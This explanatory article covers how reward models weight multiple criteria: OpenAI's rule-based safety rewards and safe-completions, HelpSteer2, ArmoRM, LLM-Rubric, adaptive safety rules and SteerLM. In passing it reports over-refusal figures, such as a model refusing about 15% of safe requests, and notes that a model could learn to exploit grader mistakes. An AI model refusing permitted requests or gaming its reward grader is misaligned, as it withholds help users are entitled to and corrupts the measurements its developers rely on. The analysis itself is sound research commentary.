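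max(0, 1 + (1.4 + 0.95w) − (1.0 + 0.05w)) = max(0, 1.4 + 0.9w)

| Weight | Polite refusal | Judgmental refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| −0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| −1.00 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| −1.56 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0 |

The two refusals tie when the weight is about −0.44. The loss reaches zero at −1.4/0.9, or about −1.56, and stays there for any lower weight. People decided that the polite refusal should rank higher, and fitting the weight determined how large a penalty this requires.

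A fitted weight therefore means something different from a physician's points in HealthBench. If the helpfulness model had scored the judgmental refusal 0.5, a weight of −0.56 would have been enough. If the grader's probabilities had been closer together, at 0.3 and 0.7, the weight would have needed to be −3.5. The policy is the same in all three cases. A large weight may reflect a helpfulness model that favors the wrong responses, or a grader whose probabilities are close together, rather than the importance of the item to the policy's writers.

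The ranking also doesn't record how much worse one response is than another. The loss requires the same one-point lead whether the next response down is a slightly wordy refusal or bomb-making instructions. Severity affects the required lead only through the number of steps between responses. If an ideal response must beat a less good one by at least a point, and that one must beat an unacceptable one by at least a point, the ideal response must beat the unacceptable one by at least two.

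A real fit has thousands of pairs and only about twenty weights, so it may not bring every pair's loss to zero. Mu and colleagues also penalised large weights, choosing the strongest penalty that didn't increase ranking errors on test data. OpenAI's post about the method, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, explains that the rules should affect the total no more than necessary, so that the other reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style. The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate.

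### Grader accuracy

The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to refine the grader's instructions, whereas Sparrow had required more than 14,000 human-labeled conversations. The OpenAI researchers tested graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. A ranking error occurs when a flawed response gets a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Grader | Items judged correctly (%) | Ranking errors, hard refusal (%) | Ranking errors, soft refusal (%) | Ranking errors, comply (%) |
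|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8 | 5.2 | 23.2 | 32.7 |
| Small | 68.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 17.3 |
| Medium | 74.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Large | 93.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Accuracy varied widely between items. The largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% about whether a response fully complied. The medium grader was right 10% of the time about whether a refusal contained extra content. The researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 responses they had used to refine the instructions, so it may be somewhat lower on new ones.

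The smallest grader did worse than chance on yes/no questions, yet the reward built on it made few ranking errors on hard refusals. It was right about insulting language only 2% of the time, which suggests that it answered "yes" to almost everything. But the fit uses probabilities, so an answer can still be informative if the grader gives "yes" a slightly higher probability when the item is true. The fit can also reverse the sign of an item's weight if the grader tends to get that item backwards. Correcting for the grader's mistakes in this way makes the total reward more reliable, but it makes those weights a poor guide to what the policy requires.

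### Results and the trade-off behind F1

Mu and colleagues compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on human safety ratings, and one trained with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the prompts as calling for compliance and 70 as calling for a hard refusal.

| Training | Not unsafe (%) | Did not refuse safe requests (%) | F1 |
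|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only when both are high. The model trained on human ratings gave no unsafe responses, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. The rule-based model refused 3% of safe requests and gave an unsafe response in just under 3% of cases.

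F1 gives the two percentages equal weight, which is itself a choice. A developer who cared mainly about preventing unsafe responses might prefer the model trained on human ratings. That model would score higher on an ordinary weighted average of the two percentages if safety had more than about 82% of the weight.

The 1.3-point lead over the helpful-only model is also uncertain, because the standard errors of the two F1 scores are 0.7 and 0.8. The models differ more clearly in a test with more unsafe requests. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 passed 85.7% of the helpful-only model's responses, 95.2% of the rule-based model's and 98.8% of those from the model trained on human ratings.

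Mu and colleagues also ran an internal evaluation that used the same items as the training reward. They acknowledge the overlap and limited it by using new prompts and by turning each probability into a yes or no without the fitted weights. Still, a model that had learned to exploit a grader's mistake would get credit for it in both training and evaluation. On the WildChat requests, the model trained with the reward scored 27 points better than the helpful-only model when measured with the items, but under 10 points better when measured with Llama Guard 2. Part of that difference could come from the overlap, although the two measures also define unsafe content differently.

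The method needed less human labour. When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 responses, a medium-sized model trained on them had an F1 of 81.5 on the internal evaluation, compared with 85.7 for the full human data and 94.1 for rule-based rewards. They call this a rough comparison because different people labelled the two sets.

### Fitted weights compared with hand-set weights

An appendix tests how much the fitting itself contributed. Mu and colleagues gave the five classes evenly spaced weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and then tried the same weights multiplied by ten. The results are for medium-sized models on the internal evaluation:

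| Weights | Not unsafe (%) | Did not refuse safe requests (%) | Ideal refusal style (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 | 94.1 |
| By hand | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 | 93.1 |
| By hand, times ten | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 92.9 |

(The appendix labels the first two columns the other way round, but the paper's text shows that this is the right order.)

The F1 scores are within about a point of each other, so fitting made little difference to the overall balance, but it had a much larger effect on refusal style. With the smaller hand-set weights, the model was safe but almost never gave the brief, neutral refusal that the policy requires, presumably because the helpfulness model's higher scores for other wording outweighed them. Multiplying the weights by ten mostly fixed the style but made the model refuse more safe requests. Since the fitted version also used the individual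 items, some of its advantage may come from the extra features.

Like the weights, the mix of training prompts affects the balance between safety and refusing safe requests. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts shifted that balance even with the reward unchanged, so a developer could write the ranking carefully and still get an unwanted result. Soft refusals were initially poor in style, and the researchers improved them by training on more prompts that call for them.

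Rule-based rewards also worked with other reward models. Adding them to a reward model trained on human safety ratings reduced refusals of safe requests by 16 percentage points. The reduction was 10 points for a reward model trained on outdated safety data.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. For these tasks, they suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. They also warn that replacing human judges with language models reduces human supervision and may amplify the models' biases. They leave the policies themselves outside the paper's scope and assume that the relevant people have already agreed on what the model should refuse.

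### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI said in its post about the method that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. Its next published methods rely less on separate items. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to learn the text of its safety policies and reason about it before answering. During reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policies scored the responses. This resembles implicit aggregation, since a single model applies the rules and weighs them.

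For GPT-5, OpenAI also changed the behaviour it wanted. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that deciding between compliance and refusal from the request alone works badly when the user's intent is unclear. Their example is a question about igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, which could come from a professional or from someone building a bomb. The new reward depends on the response:

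r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. Suppose full instructions score h = 1 and s = 0.1, a flat refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and general guidance that points to professional standards scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The instructions and the refusal each get a reward of 0.1, and the guidance gets 0.6.

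This formula has no weights to fit, but whoever sets the scales still decides how safety trades off against helpfulness. If a minor violation scores 0.8 for safety, a response with a helpfulness of 0.9 gets 0.72 and beats the general guidance. If the violation scores 0.5 instead, the response gets 0.45 and loses. With rule-based rewards, a developer could at least see the trade-off as a list of weights, even if the weights were hard to interpret.

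The approach also reverses part of the earlier policy. Under Mu and colleagues' rules, an ideal hard refusal contained only the apology and the refusal, but a hard refusal gets the lowest grade on Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale.

They tested the change with two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new-reward model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new-reward model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Because the test compared the new reward with refusal training rather than rule-based rewards, it doesn't show whether multiplying two overall scores works better than a fitted sum of many items.

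OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same work, presents rule-based rewards as the method OpenAI developed for GPT-4 and safe-completions as a further step. It doesn't specify whether GPT-5's training still included rule-based rewards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2, released that December, as largely the same as for GPT-5.

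OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a main safety metric called "not_unsafe", for which language models check whether a response contains content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The metric is close to an earlier one that Mu and colleagues used, and has almost the same name.

OpenAI has also released graders that apply a policy directly, so a developer who wants different priorities edits the policy instead of refitting weights. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open version of an internal tool that the company first trained by rewarding it for matching people's judgments. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as instructions for this grader (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

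Models still have difficulty applying whole policies. On a multi-policy test in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger open grader had an accuracy of 46.3%, the internal tool 52.2% and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. Mu and colleagues reported 93.6% for single items, but the tests are too different to compare directly.

### Other developers

Rewards with several separately judged parts have become common outside OpenAI, but developers combine the parts in different ways. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes rubrics that guide a reward model's judgment on subjective tasks such as writing, translation and emotional dialogue. The rubrics cover qualities such as clarity, creativity and emotional resonance. For other tasks, the developers use rule-based checks or run code.

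One of the baselines in *RUBAS* multiplies yes/no answers about an AI agent's behaviour, so failing any requirement reduces the reward to zero. Like OpenAI's behaviour policy, it has different requirements for different kinds of request. On a harmless request, the agent has to use a tool. On a sensitive one, every tool it uses must also be on a safe list. On a harmful one, it has to refuse and use no tools. Each formula also multiplies the result by a score for completing the response.

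A weighted sum much like OpenAI's appears in Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who train reasoning models to handle harmful requests. A language model grades four parts of each response, and the reward is

R = R_reasoning + α₁R_harmless + α₂R_consistent + α₃R_useful

The first part checks that the model's reasoning assesses whether the request is safe. The others check that neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful content, that the two agree, and that the answer offers constructive advice. For most of these checks, a second language model writes guidance for each request, such as a list of harmful details to look for. Sun and colleagues choose α₁, α₂ and α₃ before training, so unlike Mu and colleagues, they must decide directly how much weight to give harmlessness relative to usefulness.

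## Weights learned from preferences: ArmoRM and attribute reward models

Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to a ranking determined by OpenAI's policy. Other developers fit weights to choices that people or other language models made between responses. They usually weight attributes, broad qualities such as correctness or verbosity that are rated on a scale. A single reward model predicts the ratings for all the attributes.

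### HelpSteer2: five ratings and one score

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. Final agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. The high agreement is partly due to filtering, which removed about half of all annotations.

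The reward model is a language model with one extra layer that converts the model's internal representation of the end of the response into five numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between those numbers and the human ratings. Training on ratings instead of preference pairs has the advantage that a predicted 4 for correctness means the same on every prompt, whereas a conventional reward model's scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

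To train a chat model, Wang, Dong and colleagues needed a single number:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

When the 70-billion-parameter reward model was tested on RewardBench, its score also included 0.55 × complexity minus 0.4 × verbosity. An example from the annotators' guidelines shows how the five weights work. A user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments, "Yes or No".

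| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| The same answer as a full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.7 |

The researchers searched for the weights that best separated better responses from worse ones on RewardBench, so the weights reflect the benchmark's labels rather than priorities the researchers set themselves. The reported accuracies, 88.8% for this model and 92.0% for a 340-billion-parameter one, may be slightly too high because the researchers tuned the weights on the same benchmark. The effect is probably small, since five weights can't fit almost 3,000 pairs very closely.

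After reinforcement learning on the three-attribute score, a chat model's result on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though the score gave correctness a large weight. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test.

### What separate weights mean when ratings overlap

In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.85 in an earlier dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that it rose because newer models almost always write coherently, so a response's helpfulness now depends on its factual accuracy. The guidelines probably also contribute to the high correlation, because they describe helpfulness as overall quality and define correctness to include completeness. A response that leaves out part of the task should therefore lose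 points on both.

With such a high correlation, it hardly matters how the weight is divided between the two. Suppose one score gives helpfulness a weight of a and correctness a weight of b, and another score swaps them. Both ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.27, so if their correlation is ρ, the correlation between the two scores is

(2ab + ρ(a² + b²)) / (a² + b² + 2abρ)

For weights of 0.65 and 0.8, the correlation is above 0.999. Even a score based on helpfulness alone would correlate at 0.986 with one that weighted the two equally.

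The search can therefore produce quite different weights with little effect on accuracy. The list of weights printed for the 340-billion-parameter model has one number too many, apparently because "0.3" became "0, 3". If so, the search gave helpfulness a weight of 0.3 in the larger model and 0.65 in the smaller one, while the weight on correctness barely differed (0.74 and 0.8).

A response rated one point lower on correctness also tends to be rated about 0.94 points lower on helpfulness, so its score falls by about 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.94 = 1.41 rather than 0.8, before any change in coherence. The division of weight between correctness and helpfulness matters only for responses on which the two ratings diverge, such as a correct answer in the wrong format. These responses are uncommon in the data, so the preferences provide little evidence about how to divide the weight.

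### How ArmoRM works

NVIDIA's weights are the same for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) considered this too rigid, and in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* they introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses weights for each prompt. They argued that safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response, and for little when a user wants help with mathematics.

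**Predicting the attributes.** ArmoRM starts from a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers freeze so that its internal workings don't change. For each prompt x and response y, it produces a long list of numbers, f(x, y). A linear regression converts these into predicted ratings on 19 attributes, which the paper calls objectives:

rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y), for i = 1 to 19

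The ratings come from eight datasets and cover qualities such as honesty, safety and the readability of code. Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled them all to a 0–1 range. No response has ratings on all 19 attributes, so the regression ignores missing ratings.

Some attributes are near-duplicates. Helpfulness appears twice, once with ratings from people and once with ratings from GPT-4, and one dataset's correctness resembles another's truthfulness. The researchers kept them separate because different judges followed different instructions, so the weight on one helpfulness attribute doesn't measure how much helpfulness counts in total, especially since other attributes are ratings of overall quality.

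**Removing verbosity.** Most of the predicted ratings rise with verbosity, so any sum of them with positive weights would favour long responses. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each attribute:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

The researchers choose each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating has zero correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback dataset. They use rank correlation, but with ordinary correlation, which is simpler, λᵢ would be the average rise in the rating per point of verbosity. Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A long response with a helpfulness of 0.80 and a verbosity of 0.90 drops to 0.53, while a shorter one with 0.70 and 0.40 drops to 0.58 and now ranks higher.

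The correction is the same for every prompt, so a proof that needs to be long loses as much per point of verbosity as a padded reply. Longer replies can also still score higher on some kinds of prompt even when the correlation across the whole dataset is zero.

**Weighting the attributes.** A small neural network, called the gating network, takes the frozen model's representation of the prompt and produces 19 numbers z. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

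gᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₉))

The final score is

R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉

The gating network doesn't receive the response, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights, and a response can't raise its score by changing them.

The gating network learns how to set the weights from about a million preference pairs, drawn from ten datasets. Like a conventional reward model, ArmoRM predicts people's choices from the gap between two scores, but it first multiplies the gap by a scale β because its scores lie close together. This scale starts at 100 and changes during training. At β = 100, a gap of 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of two points in a conventional model.

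Training in this stage changes only the gating network and β, so the preference data can alter how much safety counts but not which responses ArmoRM rates as safe. This separates judging from weighting more strictly than in a conventional reward model, where a single round of training on preferences shapes both.

### The same ratings under two prompts

A simplified example with three attributes and invented numbers shows what the gating network can do. Responses P and Q each keep the same adjusted ratings whether the prompt is risky or mathematical, and only the weights change.

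| | Safety | Helpfulness | Correctness | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of P | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | | |
| Ratings of Q | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | | |
| Weights, risky prompt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | **0.79** |
| Weights, maths prompt | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | **0.72** | 0.58 |

Q wins under the risky prompt because it is safer, but P wins under the maths prompt, where safety has little weight. With fixed weights, the same response would win under both prompts.

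### Results on RewardBench

The table compares ArmoRM's accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs with that of the conventional reward model it started from and of NVIDIA's largest model.

| Category | ArmoRM (8B) | Conventional (8B) | NVIDIA (340B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 | 93.7 |
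| Prior Sets | 74.3 | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| **Overall** | **89.0** | **83.6** | **89.3** |
| **Overall without Prior Sets** | **90.8** | **84.7** | **92.0** |

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher overall than its starting point. The gains were largest on reasoning and difficult chat questions, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell.

Some papers give ArmoRM's score as 90.8 because they leave out Prior Sets, a category of test data from older preference datasets. *RewardBench* (2024) counts this category at half weight, partly because the data is noisy. Wang, Dong and colleagues exclude it, arguing that it favours models trained on those same datasets. ArmoRM's gating network was itself trained on data from two of those sources. Leaving the category out widens NVIDIA's lead over ArmoRM from 0.3 points to 1.2.

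Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit both the attribute ratings and the gating network for the improvement, but they report no test that separates the two. ArmoRM differs from the conventional model in having extra training data, 19 predicted ratings, a verbosity correction and prompt-dependent weights, any of which could have produced the gain. A researcher could isolate the effect of the gating network by keeping the same 19 adjusted ratings, fitting one set of fixed weights to the same preference pairs, and comparing the results with ArmoRM's. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes a later reward model whose gating network also takes only the prompt as input, and notes that fixed weights would also work in that model.

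### ArmoRM in 2026

ArmoRM is no longer among the most accurate reward models. It ranked 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Reward models score much lower on the benchmark's harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025).

ArmoRM remains popular. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) counted 42,101 downloads in 30 days in July 2026, the second-highest figure among the dedicated reward models they considered. Researchers also use its separate ratings in experiments. For example, Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, used them to test whether training methods still perform well when the mixture of preferences changes.

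Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested five well-known reward models on 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. ArmoRM preferred the safe response 84.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for Skywork, a conventional model of the same size. Its accuracy ranged from 90.5% in its best risk category to 76.4% in its worst, discrimination. ArmoRM has just one safety attribute, so the gating network can increase the weight on safety as a whole but not on discrimination alone. This can't fully explain the low score on discrimination, because that was also the weakest category for three of the other four models.

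Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested ArmoRM and Skywork on pairs that targeted helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, listed the ten components that contributed most to each model's scores for each quality, and measured how much the lists overlapped. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap was 0.88 for Skywork and between 0.50 and 0.58 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM seems to rely on different components for different qualities, which Nadaf attributes to its multi-attribute design.

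That explanation is doubtful. Nadaf's analysis replaces the gating network with a plain average of the 19 attributes, so the network can't have caused the difference. The components come unchanged from the conventional reward model that ArmoRM started from. Running the same analysis on that model would show whether the multi-attribute design has any effect.

Nadaf mainly found that a component's apparent contribution to the score is a poor predictor of its causal effect. To measure the effect, Nadaf swapped a component's activity between the better and the worse response and recorded the change in score. In ArmoRM, the ranking of components by contribution had almost no correlation with their ranking by effect (−0.03 on average). This result comes from a single response pair for each of three qualities. If it holds up, a developer who can see that a response scored 0.3 for safety, with a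 weight of 0.7, still can't easily find out how the model produced the 0.3.

### LLM-Rubric: weights for individual judges

ArmoRM adapts its weights to the prompt but combines everyone's preferences. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, instead adapt the weights to the person. Their grader, GPT-3.5, answers nine questions about a conversation between a user and a technical support chatbot. One question concerns overall satisfaction, and the others cover qualities such as concision and the choice of citations. For every question, the grader gives a probability for each possible answer. A small neural network combines these probabilities to predict how a particular judge would rate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 4. Its weights have two parts:

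weights for judge a = shared weights + adjustment for judge a

The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings by 24 judges and tested it on 223 real conversations.

| Prediction of the judge's rating | Typical error | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's own answer on satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| LLM-Rubric without adjustments for judges | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |

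The full method more than halved the grader's error. Personal adjustments contributed more than any other network feature that Hashemi and colleagues tested. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 0.82, which is lower than the error of the grader's direct answer.

A personal adjustment doesn't necessarily reflect a judge's priorities, because some judges are harsher than others. In another experiment, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the judges' own answers to the eight detailed questions, and the correlation rose to 0.72. It fell to 0.58 without personal adjustments, then rose to 0.65 when they rescaled the predictions to match how each judge used the four-point scale. By this measure, about half of the benefit of personal adjustments came from the judges' scoring habits rather than from what they valued.

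The rise from 0.35 to 0.72 also suggests that the grader's answers limited the predictions more than the weights did. But some of the rise may be a halo effect, since the same person answered the detailed questions and gave the overall rating.

### Safety rules selected for each pair

A weight can also be all or nothing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, start with 100 safety rules and use only five to compare any two responses, A and B. If sᵢ(A) is A's rating on rule i, from 0 to 1, they select the five rules with the highest values of

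|sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B)| + γ × (similarity between rule i and the prompt)

The first term favours rules that separate the two responses, the second favours rules relevant to the prompt, and the constant γ balances the two. The response with the higher average rating on the selected rules gets the label "better", and a reward model trains on these labels. To avoid rating every response on all 100 rules, Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict which five the formula would select.

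Li and colleagues use weights that depend on the responses as well as the prompt, whereas ArmoRM's depend only on the prompt. They prove that, in their mathematical model, the rules on which the responses' scores differ most carry the most information about the true preference. In practice, a large difference can also come from a rating error or concern something minor.

Unlike the ArmoRM paper, this one tests the selection separately. Li and colleagues started from the same reward model and compared several ways of labelling the training pairs. On RewardBench's safety questions, accuracy was 95.1% with the five selected rules, 93.9% with all 100 rules and 93.3% with five random rules.

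The selected rules got nine more of the 740 questions right than the full set did. They gained 15 on questions that a model should refuse but lost six on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so part of the gain is a shift towards refusal. A similar shift occurred when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs from a dataset of human preferences. Compared with the original human labels, the new ones raised accuracy on questions to refuse from about 90% to 96% and lowered it on harmless requests from 94.0% to 89.6%. All 100 rules concern safety, which may explain why the labels undervalue a useful answer to a harmless question.

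### Inferred weights and decided weights

A weight inferred from preferences describes how raters chose, whereas a developer sets a weight by deciding what should count. An inferred weight is wrong if it predicts raters' choices badly. Data on those choices can't show on its own that a developer's weight is a poor decision, even if the two weights are the same number.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose most raters prefer X, which explains the risk, to Y, which refers the user to a pharmacist. Weights fitted to their choices will favour the explanation. A clinic that wants more patients to see a pharmacist has no reason to adopt those weights, even if they describe the raters accurately. The choices also don't show why the raters preferred X. They may have valued the explanation, or they may have liked X's confident tone, which the rubric doesn't cover.

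About a third of the preference pairs for ArmoRM's gating network came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings were generated by GPT-4. To that extent, ArmoRM's weights reflect GPT-4's ratings rather than people's.

Fitted weights describe raters' preferences when the labels record what raters happened to choose. When the labels instead record what someone decided raters should choose, the weights implement that decision. Mu and colleagues' weights are an example, because they were fitted to a ranking that came from a policy.

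Many reward models combine learned weights with choices made by their designers. ArmoRM and NVIDIA's model both penalise verbosity. NVIDIA's penalty came from the weight search on RewardBench, whereas Wang, Xiong and colleagues decided that length should earn no credit and built this into ArmoRM before fitting the gating network.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues want people to be able to inspect a reward model's priorities and correct them. ArmoRM has no single safety weight to correct, because its gating network produces a new one for every prompt. A developer could still override the network's output, for instance by doubling the safety weight and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for safety, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for correctness, and P beats Q by 0.67 to 0.61. After doubling and rescaling, the weights are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25, and Q wins by 0.66 to 0.61.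 The change would probably lower ArmoRM's accuracy on the preference pairs, because the gating network was trained to fit them.

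## Choosing attribute levels at use: SteerLM

NVIDIA's weighted score and ArmoRM both combine several attribute ratings into one number before a model learns from them. SteerLM instead teaches the model what responses at different levels of each attribute look like, and users request the levels they want. Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced the method in *SteerLM* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences.

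### Training on labelled responses

The original method has four steps:

1. Researchers train an attribute predictor, a model that reads a prompt and a response and gives each attribute a level from 0 to 9. It learns from Open Assistant, a set of about 49,000 conversations with human ratings.
2. The predictor labels all the training responses, including those in about 349,000 conversations from a dataset without attribute ratings.
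3. A language model learns to write each response, given the prompt and the labels.
4. The new model writes further responses with quality set to 9. The predictor labels them with the levels they actually reached, and the model trains on those as well.

Step 3 is ordinary imitation training with the labels as extra input. It minimises −log P(y | x, v), where x is the prompt, v is the list of labels and y is the response. A poor response would normally teach a model to write poorly, but with a low quality label it teaches the model what low quality looks like. Dong and colleagues could therefore use all of Open Assistant instead of only its best responses.

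The table shows an invented training example and a request, using five attributes that NVIDIA later rated from 0 to 4.

| | Training example | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets? | The same question |
| Labels | helpfulness:2, correctness:3, coherence:4, complexity:1, verbosity:0 | helpfulness:4, correctness:4, coherence:4, complexity:1, verbosity:1 |
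| Response | "It can raise your blood pressure." | The model writes it |

The labels are plain text between the prompt and the response. NVIDIA's tutorial *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method* lists nine attributes in its request, and users steer the model by editing the attributes' numeric values.

### What the user can change

The labels in each request determine how much correctness matters compared with brevity, so the developer does not set weights for them during training. A clinic could request simple, short answers for patients and complex, detailed ones for pharmacists without retraining the model.

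The list of attributes is fixed, however, so if the clinic wants more referrals to a pharmacist, it has no label to change. The meaning of each level is also fixed by the people who rated the training data. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used about 200 raters, all in the United States, and they warn that people elsewhere may have different ideas of what is helpful.

The same attribute level can mean different things in different models. Responses averaged 497 characters in the HelpSteer data and 1,493 in its successor, HelpSteer2, but the average verbosity rating rose only from 1.5 to 2.0. When NVIDIA's researchers switched to the newer data, they lowered their default levels for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2 because this produced better responses.

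### How closely responses follow the levels

Early demonstrations found that some settings had much more effect than others:

| Attribute | Measurement | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Average characters | 422 | 1,125 |
| Complexity | US school grade needed to read the text | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Toxicity | Automatic toxicity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.104 |

The verbosity setting more than doubled response length, but the complexity setting changed the reading level by less than one school grade. Even at the highest toxicity setting, responses to 100 provocative prompts were barely toxic on average. The model may have seen too few toxic responses to learn what a toxicity rating of 9 means.

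A label can also override the prompt. When Dong and colleagues asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, the model replied that it didn't know any. They suggest this could suit a formal chatbot. But a user who asks for a joke presumably wants one, and a setting of 6 out of 9 does not obviously mean no humour at all.

### SteerLM 2.0

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues point out that the original training does not force responses to match the requested levels. The model imitates labelled examples, and nothing penalises it if its own response to "verbosity:1" is long. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage that trains the model towards an explicit target, which comes from Bayes' rule:

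P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

Here, a is the set of requested levels. P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary model, trained without labels, would write response y to prompt x. P(a | x, y) is the attribute predictor's estimate of the probability that the response has the requested levels. The predictor outputs a single number per attribute, so the researchers use a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, to give nearby levels some probability.

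Suppose a user requests low verbosity and only three responses are possible:

| Response | P(y \| x) | P(a \| x, y) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Short | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The long response falls from 60% to 15%. The medium response is still slightly ahead of the short one. The short response fits the request better, but it is a less likely answer to the question.

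A real prompt has far too many possible responses to list, so the original SteerLM model writes ten for each of 20,000 prompts. Each response yᵢ gets a weight

wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

where Q′ is the probability that the original SteerLM model would write it. Dividing by Q′ corrects for the fact that this model produces some responses more often than others. The researchers rescale the ten weights to add up to 1. They do the same with the ratios Q(yᵢ | a, x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x), where Q is the model in training. A response becomes more likely if its share of the weights exceeds its share of the ratios. At the start the two models are identical, so any response with more than a tenth of the total weight becomes more likely.

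In principle, this stage should cover many combinations of levels. Wang and colleagues trained on only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence set to 4 and complexity and verbosity set to 2. They wanted good responses, and their main comparison measures quality rather than how closely responses match the requested levels, so it doesn't show whether the correction makes other settings work better. By training on one combination, the developers also went back to choosing the priorities themselves.

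### Comparisons with preference training, 2023–2024

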